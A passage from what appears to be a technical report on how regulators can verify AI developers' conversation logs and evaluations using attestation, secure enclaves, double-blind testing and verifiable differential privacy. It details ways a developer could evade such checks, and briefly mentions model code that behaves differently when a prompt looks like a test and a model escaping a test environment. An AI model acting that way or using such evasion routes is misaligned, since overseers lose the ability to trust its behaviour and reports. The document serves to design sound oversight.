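Remote attestation, like a zero-knowledge proof, can't show that the developer supplied all the conversations. If 30 of the 40 conversations were missing from the log, it would still produce a genuine report of 10. Unless the developer had committed to a log earlier, it could even try several doctored logs in private and send only the report it liked best.

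The report also doesn't define "substantive help", so the program has to. If the program adds up labels from the developer's reviewers, it costs almost nothing to run, but the count will include the reviewers' mistakes. The regulator could instead have an AI model judge the 2,000 flagged conversations inside the enclave. At 1,024 tokens per conversation and the prototype's average speed and price, this would take one enclave about 13 days and cost about $119. Splitting the work among several enclaves would take less time. However, Llama-3.1-8B might be a poor judge of what helps someone build a biological weapon, and a better model would probably need a GPU.

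The regulator could get more from attestation by applying it to the machines that serve users. Suppose each machine had to load agreed software that signs a hash of every conversation as it happens. If the developer loaded software that rewrote helpful replies as refusals before signing, the regulator would see a different software hash in the machine's report. Attestation could thus help show that the records were true when the developer made them, which a proof about the finished log can't do.

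The developer could still delete records. Schnabl and colleagues note that their enclaves have no permanent storage, so the log would have to sit on disks that the developer controls. The software could number the conversations and sign each number, so that a deletion would leave a visible gap. It would need a counter that keeps its value when the machine restarts, or the developer could reuse numbers after a restart. O'Gara and colleagues list counters that can only go up among the components that such hardware needs.

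The developer could also send some conversations to a machine outside the scheme. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that today's commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to record their own use, and looks for indirect signs of use in their speed and memory. Such signs might expose a large hidden operation, but would be very unlikely to expose 30 conversations, which would occupy a GPU for a few minutes in a quarter.

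Users' software could close this gap by refusing to send a message to any machine that did not attest that it was running the agreed logging software. Schnabl and colleagues' third protocol already lets users check a machine before they write to it. As with receipts, the check would be more convincing if an app other than the developer's performed it.

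## Secure enclaves

Attestation usually comes with a secure enclave, which hides a program's data from whoever operates the machine. A regulator and a developer can therefore each put a secret into the same enclave and get back only the result they agreed to share.

A secure enclave lets the regulator hide part of its question. In the worked question, the regulator might judge "substantive help" against a confidential list of the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. The list would be dangerous if it leaked, and a developer that had read it would know which replies to rewrite.

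### How two secrets meet in one machine

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave protects its data. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in the computer's main memory. No software can read this key, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk. Anyone examining the memory or disk from outside should find only scrambled data.

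Encryption would not protect the data if the software inside the enclave leaked it, or if an administrator could log in and change the program after the attestation. The enclave therefore needs an operating system with the keyboard, screen and remote login disabled, and applications that can send out almost no data.

As in the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the regulator and the developer check the enclave's attestation report before they encrypt the list and the log for it. If the report shows unexpected software, neither sends anything.

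The millionaires' problem is a puzzle with the same structure. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could both read a short program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave has loaded it, and upload their balances. The enclave would output which of them is richer, delete everything and shut down. AI evaluations are harder because the programs can be secret too. A developer's code for running its model may reveal how the developer built the model, and a regulator's code may reveal what the regulator is looking for.

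### Approving code that one side cannot fully read

OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets each side black out parts of its code. Trask and colleagues reason that even a secret program consists of elementary steps, such as adding two tables of numbers, that are not secret themselves. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, which excludes anything that could send data out of the enclave. Each side reads the visible parts of the other's code, and the enclave runs the code only after both approve.

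The list of permitted operations is better at protecting secrets than at ensuring that the result is true. Hidden model code that uses only permitted arithmetic could still behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. The regulator would know that this code could not copy the prompts, but not what it computed.

The developer faces a different risk, because the regulator's hidden code could encode fragments of a conversation in the digits of a long answer. The developer can limit this risk by fixing the answer's format in advance. For example, a whole number between 0 and 2,000 carries at most 11 bits of information, enough to spell out about two letters.

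The two sides also decide before the run who will receive the result. In the worked question, it should go directly to the regulator, because a developer that saw the answer first might withhold it if it was 40. Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off but, according to Trask and colleagues, has no other special power over it. A host that can't see the results can't block only the unfavorable ones, unless it has already worked out the answer from its own copy of the log. Hiding the regulator's criteria makes the answer harder to work out.

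### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried the procedure in 2024, in the trial that Beers and Toner described. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

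The institute and Anthropic each ran a server that held its own asset and a mock version of it. A researcher could write the test using the mock versions. Both organisations then reviewed and signed all the code without seeing each other's assets. The model and data went to the enclave over an encrypted channel. The researcher received the result, and the enclave deleted what remained and shut down.

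The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4 per cent. People spent the rest preparing the computation and agreeing to it.

This estimate is probably too low for real secrets. GPT-2's architecture is public, and the pilot did not try to hide it. Lawyers and security staff would take much longer to review a company's private code. A regulator could save time by reusing an approved program, since a count that both sides accepted in one quarter should need little review in the next. The participants also asked for a simple sign that the enclave was sound, like the lock icon in a web browser.

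### The 2026 evaluations of Gemini

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced two evaluations that used real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the main purpose was to keep test questions out of a model's training. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

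Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts that MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, had withheld from all models. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

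OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses themselves. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, gives no scores, so it provides evidence that the procedure works but no evidence about how safe the model is.

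| | 2024 pilot | 2026 evaluation with AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, as a stand-in | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Test material | Five rows of public data | Unreleased prompts |
| Host | Microsoft's cloud | Google's cloud |
| Hardware | AMD processor, NVIDIA H100 | Intel processor, NVIDIA H100 |
| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Could both sides inspect all the code? | Yes | No |

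Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps between their design and what they ran. Gemini depends on some of Google's private code, and rewriting it with openly available components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and the list of permitted operations could not cover all of it, limits that AVERI knew about and accepted.

The second gap was the enclave's operating system. Nobody outside Google can reproduce a build exactly, because each one uses Google's private signing keys as an input. Google does publish the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process.

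In the design, each participant checks the attestation report itself and does not have to rely on a central service. In practice, Google owned the model, hosted the enclave, and used its own service to sign and verify the report.

These gaps matter more together. An evaluator who cannot read some of the code would want a reproducible operating system around it, and one who has neither readable code nor a reproducible system would want an independent party to check the attestation. AVERI had good evidence that Google's staff could not casually read its prompts, but much weaker evidence against a deliberate effort by Google to read them. Google had little reason to try in a pilot meant to build trust, but a developer whose licence depended on the result might have more.

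### Testing a model and searching its records

The Gemini evaluations involved sending secret prompts to a model, while the worked question is about records of what a model has already done. An enclave can serve both purposes, but the regulator needs different assurances for each.

A test requires the right weights to be in the enclave, and the regulator can compare them with the model the developer runs for the public. A question about records requires the complete log, and the regulator usually has no second copy to compare it with. If the developer removes 30 of 40 relevant conversations before loading the log, the enclave will protect the remaining ones and return a count of 10.

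OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a project that raised this problem. The research group EleutherAI held a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents, and an outside evaluator used PySyft to search it for three relatively harmless biological agents. OpenMined identified a need to assure evaluators that the search had run as specified and was "based on the data promised for analysis". An enclave can give the first assurance, but it cannot establish that the dataset is complete.

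The project also showed that it is hard to write a good search for data one cannot see. The search found 79 per cent of the documents about a common soil bacterium but only 57 per cent of those about influenza. Of the documents it returned for a respiratory virus, only 11 per cent were relevant. The project team could calculate these figures because it knew which documents the search should have found. A regulator with a secret definition of "substantive help" would not know which conversations its program should find, so it should first try the program on conversations it can read. Otherwise, the program might find only 10 of the 40 relevant conversations in a complete log.

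Committing to the log early is more useful when the criteria are secret, because the developer cannot learn from one quarter's question which replies to rewrite the next quarter.

An enclave could also compare the developer's log with someone else's records. For example, a cloud company that passes requests to the developer could load its list of requests into the same enclave, and a program could look for requests with no matching conversation in the log. Neither company would have to show its records to the other. The comparison could reveal deleted conversations, but only those that went through the cloud company. It could reveal rewritten replies only if the cloud company had also kept the replies or their hashes.

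### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

A developer could load a cautious model into the enclave and serve a more permissive one to the public. The usual remedy is to compare hashes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that an enclave hash the weights and the code that runs them during an evaluation, so that an inspector can compare these hashes with ones taken at training and deployment. The paper estimates that the method will be ready in one to four years, and leaves open whether the enclaves in existing AI chips can be made secure enough.

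Trask and colleagues describe no such comparison between the Gemini evaluations and the machines that serve the public. A regulator could make one only if those machines also attested to their weights. It could then connect as an ordinary customer, at times the developer could not predict, and request an attestation report from whichever machine answered.

Matching weights would not be enough, because the same weights can produce different answers depending on the software around them. A developer might put a strict filter in front of the model during the test and leave it out in ordinary service. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes an attestation that also covers the serving code, the filters, the settings for choosing each word and any software that steers the model's internal values. The developer would sign every change to these settings and record it in a log that outsiders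 could check for tampering.

Identifying models by their hashes would require a rule about updates, since each update produces a new hash. A regulator that demanded a new test after every change would either delay harmless fixes or face more tests than it could handle. It could instead keep a dated register of approved hashes and decide which kinds of change need a new evaluation. The register would also help with the worked question by showing whether the developer had replaced its model halfway through the quarter.

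Another approach lets the deployed model run outside an enclave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the developer divides the model's layers into blocks, records the values that pass between them as the model runs, and gives the client hashes of those values. An enclave can later rerun parts of the computation and compare the results. The enclave does not slow down the main computation, but the comparison must allow for small rounding differences. A regulator would need to show that a dishonest developer could not hide a meaningful change within that allowance.

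Developers have their own reasons to want such checks. According to the published account of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, proof of which model is running would help developers detect tampering by their own staff. Schnabl and colleagues point out that it would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such proof in court to show that the model driving during an accident had passed its audit.

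### Models spread over many chips

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The most powerful models have weights that take up several terabytes, so a developer has to spread them over many GPUs, and the enclave has to protect the connections between them too. Ansari's objection that GPU enclaves did not support this is now partly out of date.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran enclaves across several of NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs. A customer can have a protected group of one, two, four or eight GPUs while other customers use the rest of the GPUs in the same machine. However, the host still operates the switches that connect the GPUs, and the customer cannot yet get an attestation of the software that controls those switches or of the routes it has set up. If the developer is the host, the regulator has to take both on trust.

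Secure enclaves slow computation modestly, but the amount depends heavily on the set-up. Yin and Wang found that enclaves reduced the rate at which B300 GPUs served language models by 13 to 27 per cent. The GPUs calculated at almost full speed, and most of the delay came from moving data between them and the main processor. Changing one setting recovered 57 per cent of the loss in one kind of workload.

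Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of about 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured models on up to eight B200 GPUs. The loss was 30 to 40 per cent with poor configurations, and 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of protection, so they have an interest in low figures. But they changed only the enclave settings between paired runs on the same machine, which makes the comparison fairly convincing.

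Both papers suggest that Schnabl and colleagues were too pessimistic when they expected a fivefold overhead on GPUs with enclave support. Even a loss of 27 per cent would hardly matter for a test of a few thousand prompts. But if a regulator wanted every machine that serves the public to run in an enclave, that loss would mean the developer needed about 37 per cent more machines to handle the same traffic.

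Size is still an obstacle for the largest models. Eight B200s together have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, and eight B300s have about 2.3. A model that needs more has to run on several machines, and neither paper measured enclaves linked across machines. Trask and colleagues name this as the next step. The report on the 2024 pilot had already warned that larger clusters would create new ways for details of a model to leak.

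These limits hardly affect the worked question, which fits on one machine.

### When the developer owns the machine

Researchers have broken enclaves that were already in commercial use, so critics can reasonably question whether a regulator should rely on them, especially when the company under investigation owns the machine.

Trask and colleagues argue that the host and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to defeat an enclave's protection, and that a user can feel safe if the two have too little reason to do so. This argument is sensible when the host is a cloud company with no stake in the result, but weaker when the host is the developer, which already has a motive to collude.

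The 2024 pilot's report was more optimistic, concluding that any of the parties could host the enclave because attestation would reveal whether the software was genuine. That reasoning holds if the host tampers only with software. According to the account of the AViD workshop, however, enclaves usually give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and attestations from a data centre controlled by a hostile state are probably not enough on their own. A developer that owns the machine can spend as long as it likes attacking the hardware. Yin and Wang also note that access controls, not encryption, protect the memory inside the GPU.

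For the worked question, though, an unverified log is probably a bigger weakness than the hardware. A developer that wants to hide 30 conversations can delete them before it loads the log, which takes no special skill. Breaking into a chip would require experts and equipment, and would be much harder to pass off as an accident.

The regulator has more reason to insist on an independent host when it supplies secret material, such as test prompts, than when it asks for a simple count. A developer that obtained the prompts could train its model to pass this test and later ones, and the regulator might never find out. The most dangerous material, such as a list of key steps towards a biological weapon, could also harm people outside the dispute if it leaked.

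The regulator can also reduce the risk on a machine that the developer owns. The attestation report includes the version of the chip's built-in software, so the regulator can reject machines that lack the latest security fixes. Trask and colleagues add that this software is the same for every user, which makes it hard for a host to target one user with a special version. Sealed enclosures that record tampering would also help. The workshop account describes sensors that measure a machine's power use. Their readings give only a rough picture of what the machine is doing, but they do not come from the developer's software.

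### Neutral hosts and several manufacturers

If an independent company hosted the enclave, the developer would not control the hardware. The 2024 pilot, for example, used Microsoft's cloud, which neither participant owned. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon all build AI models, so the largest cloud companies are not always neutral about a competitor. Each would also be a poor host for an investigation of its own models.

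A regulator could host the enclave itself. This would protect its prompts, but the developer's weights, or its users' conversations, would then sit in a government building, with only the chip to keep officials from reading them. That would be hard to reconcile with oversight in which regulators can only ask questions.

A separate public laboratory looks like a better compromise. *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (NIST, 2026) announced an agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, to research evaluations in which models, data or tests have to stay confidential. NIST has also started a program that tests AI models on hidden data in its own isolated environment. The program is voluntary and begins with image analysis, but in it a public body holds the test material and runs the machines.

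The regulator could also repeat the count on hardware from several manufacturers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest for audits, but this would create more copies of the secrets. There is less choice of GPUs, since the 2024 pilot and the AVERI evaluation used processors from different companies but the same model of NVIDIA GPU.

For the worked question, the regulator could avoid most of this trade-off by accepting the developer's labels. Each enclave would then need only the conversations' flags, labels and hashes, not their text, so a second or third copy would expose little about any user.

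## Differential privacy

One count of flags and labels reveals little about any user, but someone who sees enough counts may work out which users the model helped, even without seeing a conversation. Differential privacy limits this leak, usually by adding random noise to each answer. However, a developer can also blame the noise for a false number.

### How exact answers leak

Suppose the regulator in the worked question learns that the model gave substantive help in 40 of the 2,000 flagged conversations. It then asks for the count excluding conversations from Liechtenstein and gets 39. If only one flagged conversation came from Liechtenstein, the regulator knows that the model helped that user. Neither question names anybody, so a reviewer at the developer could easily approve both.

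A longer series of questions can expose everyone's data, even if each answer is only a total. For example, a conversation might count as 1 if the model helped and 0 if it refused. If the total is 1 for conversations A and B, 1 for B and C, and 2 for A and C, then the model must have helped in A and C and refused in B.

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, studied databases of this kind, in which every record is a 1 or a 0 and every question asks for the total over some group of records. They found that an attacker can reconstruct the records even when the answers contain small errors. According to *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012), privacy fails for *n* records after roughly *n* log *n* random questions if the error in each answer is well below √*n*. For 2,000 conversations, that means about 20,000 questions with errors well below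 45. The attacker's computer looks for the set of ones and zeros that best fits all the answers.

This has also worked in practice. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes an attack on Diffix, a system that added noise to its answers to questions about private data. The original attack required a full list of the ID numbers in the data, which an outsider might not have. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, scientists at the US Census Bureau attacked the bureau's own statistics, which helped convince it to use differential privacy for the 2020 census.

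*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that many databases may fit the same published statistics, so an attacker can't always tell which one is real. A regulator that asks ten broad questions a quarter gets far too few answers to reconstruct the log. It is more likely to expose someone by asking two narrow questions, like the pair about Liechtenstein. Full reconstruction becomes a realistic worry if many researchers can question the same log and pool their answers.

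### The definition

Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any answer. Let *M* be the procedure that turns a record set into a noisy answer, and let *D* and *D*′ be two record sets that differ in one record. Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, give the standard definition. For every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

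The smaller the number ε (epsilon), the stronger the protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure, which some methods set to zero. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, exp(ε) is about 1.105. If an answer has a 20 per cent chance of being given when a certain conversation is in the log, it then has a chance of between about 18 and 22 per cent when that conversation is left out. Anyone who sees the answer learns very little about whether the log contains the conversation.

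The amount of noise depends on the question's sensitivity, written Δ, which is the most that one record can change the true answer. For a count of conversations, Δ is 1. A common method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The average size of the noise is Δ/ε, so a count with an ε of 0.1 is off by 10 on average. The chance that the noise is −*x* or lower is

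½ × exp(−ε*x*/Δ)

Sun and He use a version that produces only whole numbers, because rounding errors in a computer's decimals can leak information. This version gives almost the same probabilities.

Privacy losses add up over several questions, a property called composition. Ten answers with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1, and tighter formulas can give a lower total over many questions. The privacy budget is the largest total that the two sides allow for one record set. Once the regulator has used up the budget, it can ask no more questions about that quarter's log. Both sides therefore need a shared record of how much of the budget each question used. Otherwise the developer could avoid an awkward question by claiming that earlier ones had exhausted the budget.

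### What the noise protects

Differential privacy protects the people in the data, but it does not check that the log is complete or that the developer counted correctly. Facebook added privacy noise to the dataset that lacked half of its American users, and the noise did not reveal the omission.

Differential privacy doesn't protect the company's totals either. If a developer considers it a trade secret that its model handled 100 million conversations, noise of about 10 won't hide anything a competitor would want to know. If a developer objects to a question because the answer is commercially secret, adding noise won't resolve the objection, and a regulator should be suspicious if the developer offers it.

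### Noise as an excuse

Suppose the developer answers the worked question with 10, and an audit later finds 40. The developer says it counted correctly and drew noise of −30. Whether this is believable depends on ε and on what the noise was meant to protect.

| What one record means | ε | Average size of the noise | Chance of −30 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 1 | About 1 in 20 trillion |
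| One conversation | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5% |
| One conversation | 0.05 | 20 | 11% |
| One user, with up to 10 flagged conversations | 1 | 10 | 2.5% |
| One user, with up to 10 flagged conversations | 0.1 | 100 | 37% |

At an ε of 1, with protection for single conversations, the excuse is absurd. At 0.1, it is weak but possible, because an honest developer would give an answer this low about 2.5 per cent of the time. That figure isn't the probability that the developer is honest, which also depends on how likely the developer was to lie in the first place.

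Protecting whole users makes the excuse much better. Someone who wants help with a weapon may try several times, and noise that hides one attempt may not hide ten. If the two sides treat each user as one record and count at most ten conversations per user, Δ rises to 10 and the noise becomes ten times as large. The limit can also distort the count itself. If one user accounted for 25 of the 40 conversations, the program would count only ten of that user's conversations, and the total before noise would be 25 rather than 40.

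The developer could also cheat with genuine noise. At an ε of 0.1 for each conversation, it could draw the noise repeatedly and report the lowest result. In 28 draws, it would have about an even chance of getting −30 or lower at least once. If it deleted the other 27 draws, its records could then show a real draw from the correct distribution.

Asking again helps the regulator somewhat, because the errors partly cancel out if the developer draws fresh noise for each answer. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 14 for one answer and 4.5 for the average of ten. The chance that noise alone would make that average 30 too low is less than one in a million. But a developer that starts from a false count of 10 each time will give ten answers that average about 10. Repeating the question stops the developer from plausibly blaming noise for a low average, but it doesn't reveal the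 true number, so the regulator still needs the audit.

Averaging repeated answers also uses the privacy budget poorly. Ten answers with an ε of 0.1 use as much of the budget as one answer with an ε of 1, whose standard deviation is only 1.4. The developer can prevent averaging by saving its first noisy answer and returning it every time, which uses no more of the budget.

A regulator that audits several answers could instead check whether the errors consistently favor the developer. Noise added honestly is as likely to make the developer look worse as better, so the chance that ten errors in a row would all make it look better is 1 in 1,024.

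Developers may also want more noise than privacy requires. *Certifying Private Probabilistic Mechanisms* (Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) warns that a company could add it to avoid scrutiny. The paper gives the example of Meta, which settled a discrimination lawsuit over its advertising system and agreed to report statistics to outside auditors. It was unclear how Meta could protect its users in those reports and still convince the auditors that the figures were true. The regulator should at least fix ε, Δ and the type of noise before the developer runs the program, so that the developer can't later choose an ε that suits its account.

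### Proving that the noise is honest

*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2023) addresses cases where the curator, who holds the data and publishes the statistics, is dishonest. In its example, a vote on pizza toppings, the curator tampers with the count so that pineapple wins and blames any discrepancy on the random noise added for privacy. The voters can't ask to see the noise, because anyone who knows it can subtract it and recover the exact count.

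In Biswas and Cormode's solution, the curator (here, the developer) and the verifier (the regulator) generate the noise together, so that neither can control it and only the curator knows it. The developer flips *N* fair coins, each worth 0 or 1, and adds their total to the true count. That total is usually close to *N*/2, so the regulator subtracts *N*/2 from the answer, which leaves the true count plus random noise centred on zero. The procedure for one developer and one regulator has five steps.

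1. The developer publishes a commitment to each record's value, which is 1 if the record belongs in the count and 0 if it doesn't.
2. The developer secretly chooses *N* coins, publishes a commitment to each, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that each is 0 or 1.
3. The two sides then generate *N* public coins. Each side commits to random numbers, both reveal them, and the sums decide the coins. A coin is fair if at least one side chose its number at random.
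4. Wherever the public coin is 1, the developer flips its secret coin. Where the public coin is 0, it leaves the secret coin alone.
5. The developer adds the resulting coins to the true count and sends the total to the regulator, which checks it against the commitments.

For example, a developer that wants low noise might choose the secret coins 0, 0, 0, 0. If the public coins are 1, 0, 1, 1, the final coins are also 1, 0, 1, 1, and the developer has gained nothing. The regulator sees the public coins but not the secret ones, so it can't work out the final ones.

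The check in the last step relies on commitments that anyone can add up without opening them. A commitment to *x* has the form *g*ˣ*h*ʳ, where *g* and *h* are public and *r* is a random number that hides *x*. Multiplying two commitments gives

*g*ˣ*h*ʳ × *g*ʸ*h*ˢ = *g*ˣ⁺ʸ*h*ʳ⁺ˢ

which is a commitment to *x* + *y*. The regulator multiplies the commitments to all the records and all the final coins. The result must match the developer's total, so the regulator can check the sum without learning any of its parts.

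If the check succeeds, the answer is the sum of the committed values plus fair noise. The developer can no longer deliberately subtract 30 or redraw the noise until it likes the result. The exact count stays hidden, so the regulator still can't tell whether an answer of 10 came from a true count of 10 or 40, but it knows that any difference is due to chance.

### Cost and assumptions

Biswas and Cormode timed the procedure on a laptop-class processor with a million records and 262,144 coins. The stages took about 19 seconds in total, excluding network time. Most of that time went into proving and checking that the secret coins were 0 or 1.

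They associate this number of coins with an ε of 0.88, but their formula gives about 0.05, which would mean much stronger protection but also much more noise. The number of heads in 262,144 coin flips has a standard deviation of 256, which would hide a count of 40.

Coin-flip noise is also inefficient. For an ε of 0.1 and a δ of about one in a thousand, the early method's formula requires about 76,000 coins, which produce noise with a standard deviation of 138. With that much noise, the answer to the worked question would have been verifiable but nearly useless. Bell and colleagues use a tighter formula for the same kind of noise, which requires about 6,100 coins and gives a standard deviation of 39. Laplace noise with the same ε has a standard deviation of 14 and needs no δ.

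The guarantee also assumes that nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem for very large numbers. A developer that could solve it could open a commitment to a different value and so forge answers. Biswas and Cormode prove that some such assumption is unavoidable, because no method can be secure against both a curator and a verifier with unlimited computing power.

The assumption about inputs matters more for oversight. In Biswas and Cormode's full design, the people in the data commit to their own values, so a curator that drops or changes one gets caught. Voters can do this because they know how they voted, but the users in the worked question don't know whether the monitoring software flagged them. The developer would have to commit to the values for them, and it could doctor the log first.

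Bell and colleagues adapt the idea to a single untrusted curator. They argue that Biswas and Cormode's definition is impossible to meet in that case, because it requires the verifier to catch any output that differs from the correct one, but a random procedure has no single correct output. They instead require the chance of detection to match how much the curator's distribution differs from the agreed one. Their main analysis assumes an honest commitment to the data, so it does not solve the input problem either.

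This version suits a regulator because most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. In a test on 7,000 census records, a question about high incomes took about 2 milliseconds to answer and 38 microseconds to check, after a much longer setup. A public registrar could do the setup with the developer without seeing any data. The public coins could come from a beacon, a service that regularly publishes random numbers. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) notes that combining several beacons gives fair coins as long as one is truly random. A court could then check the answer years later without having taken part.

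The coins have to come from outside the developer. Bell and colleagues show that generating them by hashing the developer's own commitments, the usual shortcut in zero-knowledge proofs, is insecure for random noise, because the developer could keep trying new secret coins until the hash produced noise it liked.

### Faster proofs since 2025

Newer methods are much faster. Sun and He's method for proving that a developer drew Laplace noise correctly is between 50 and about 4 million times faster than Biswas and Cormode's. The gain is largest when ε is small. At an ε of 0.001, the older method took more than 30 minutes for a single count. Sun and He need far fewer coins because they build each binary digit of the noise from a biased coin. The errors in their answers were almost identical to those of ordinary Laplace noise, so the regulator would lose hardly any accuracy by asking for proof.

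Sun and He also allow for several dishonest parties. In their example, an outside auditor checks figures from a bank whose departments may all be colluding. Two departments could choose noise values that each look correct but cancel out, such as 30 and −30. Independent public coins for each department prevent this. The auditor can also demand proof that the records are valid, which would rule out a transaction dated 221 BC but probably not a believable forgery.

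*Noisette* (Pang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) extends certified noise to any distribution over whole numbers and to continuous noise. They report that their protocols are orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) extends certified noise to medians, which would suit a question such as how quickly the developer typically reviews a flagged conversation. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), each user's device adds noise to its own report before sending it. The device and the server both supply random numbers for this, so neither can bias the result.

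A regulator willing to trust the hardware could use attested software, which is simpler. The agreed program could count the conversations and draw the noise inside a secure enclave, then send the result directly to the regulator. This requires correct noise software, which is hard to write. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) lists wrong sensitivities and badly scaled noise among the common faults in privacy libraries. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2025) presents code for Laplace and Gaussian noise with machine-checked proofs of correctness, and Amazon Web Services already uses it. The enclave would also have to run each question only once, because otherwise the developer could block unwelcome results and try again.

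Testing a program's answers is a poor substitute for reading its code. *GPM* (2025) describes tampered noise that no practical test can distinguish from real Gaussian noise, but that lets someone with a secret key learn much more about the data than the noise should allow. This attack threatens users' privacy more than the accuracy of the count, but a regulator that requires noise to protect users should want to know that the noise works.

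### Rare events and large counts

Even if a developer adds noise honestly, the noise can make an answer useless. Its average size is the same whether the true count is 40 or 100 million, so it matters most when the count is small.

| Question | True count | Average error, protecting one conversation (ε = 0.1) | Average error, protecting one user with up to 10 conversations (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
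| Flagged conversations with substantive help | 40 | 25% | 250% |
| Flagged conversations | 2,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| All conversations (assuming the same limit of 10 per user) | 100 million | 0.00001% | 0.0001% |

Regulators of AI often care about rare events, such as help with a weapon or an escape from a test environment, and may want to know whether one happened even once. Differential privacy rules out a reliable answer because, by definition, one record must not noticeably change the result. If zero cases and one case were equally likely beforehand, a regulator would guess correctly at most 52.5 per cent of the time with an ε of 0.1, and at most 73 per cent with an ε of 1.

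This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so no other form of noise can avoid it. Some researchers have therefore looked at other definitions. *PAC to the Future* (2026) notes that the noise needed to protect a small dataset can make the results almost unusable. It develops proofs for PAC privacy, a related approach that fits the amount of noise to the data and can sometimes add less. A count that depends on one person's conversation would still be hard to report accurately without revealing something about that person.

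Large counts stay fairly accurate after differential privacy adds noise, so the method suits questions about how many people use a model, how often its filters intervene or how flagged conversations divide among broad topics. A regulator could reasonably accept noisy answers to these questions.

### Better answers for regulators

The simplest remedy is to give the regulator a larger privacy budget than the public. With an ε of 1 for each conversation, the answer to the worked question would be off by 1 on average. The regulator could also divide its budget unevenly. If the total were 1, it might use 0.9 for the count of 40 dangerous conversations and 0.02 for each of five large counts. The first answer would be off by about 1.1 on average and each of the others by 50, which is 2.5 per cent of a count of 2,000.

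This works less well when the noise has to protect all of a user's conversations together. With a limit of ten conversations per user, reducing the average error to 2 would require an ε of 5. One user's data could then make some answers about 148 times as likely, so the formal guarantee would be fairly weak.

The regulator could instead receive exact answers and be required by law to keep them secret. Officials already handle tax files and medical records on these terms, and an exact count of 40 out of 2,000 is much less sensitive than either. The regulator could check the count with an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, and the developer couldn't blame a discrepancy on noise. Someone would still have to watch for narrow groups and for pairs of questions that isolate one user. A minimum group size of 100 conversations would not be enough, because both Liechtenstein questions covered nearly 2,000.

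Legal secrecy and differential privacy solve different problems. Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that people usually blame a loss of privacy on a failure to control who gets information or what they use it for. Differential privacy addresses the loss that occurs when those controls work perfectly but the statistics themselves reveal information about individuals. A regulator that asks a few questions and publishes nothing mostly needs the controls, but it needs to add noise to statistics that anyone can read, combine and keep.

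This favours a third arrangement, in which the regulator receives exact answers and adds noise only to what it publishes. The public might read that the model gave substantive help in about 37 flagged conversations, while the regulator and any court would use the exact count of 40. The regulator would draw the noise itself, or use public coins if people suspected it of favouring the developer. For the worked question, this arrangement looks better than sending the regulator a noisy answer, because the count is small, the regulator may have to act on it, and one total reveals almost nothing about any user.

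The case for noisy answers is stronger if the regulator lets many outside researchers question the log, or if the regulator's own security is poor. In those cases, the developer should commit to the exact count and also prove that it drew the noise fairly. An auditor with access to the log could later open that commitment and compare the count with the records, without arguing about what the noise might have been.

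## Spot audits

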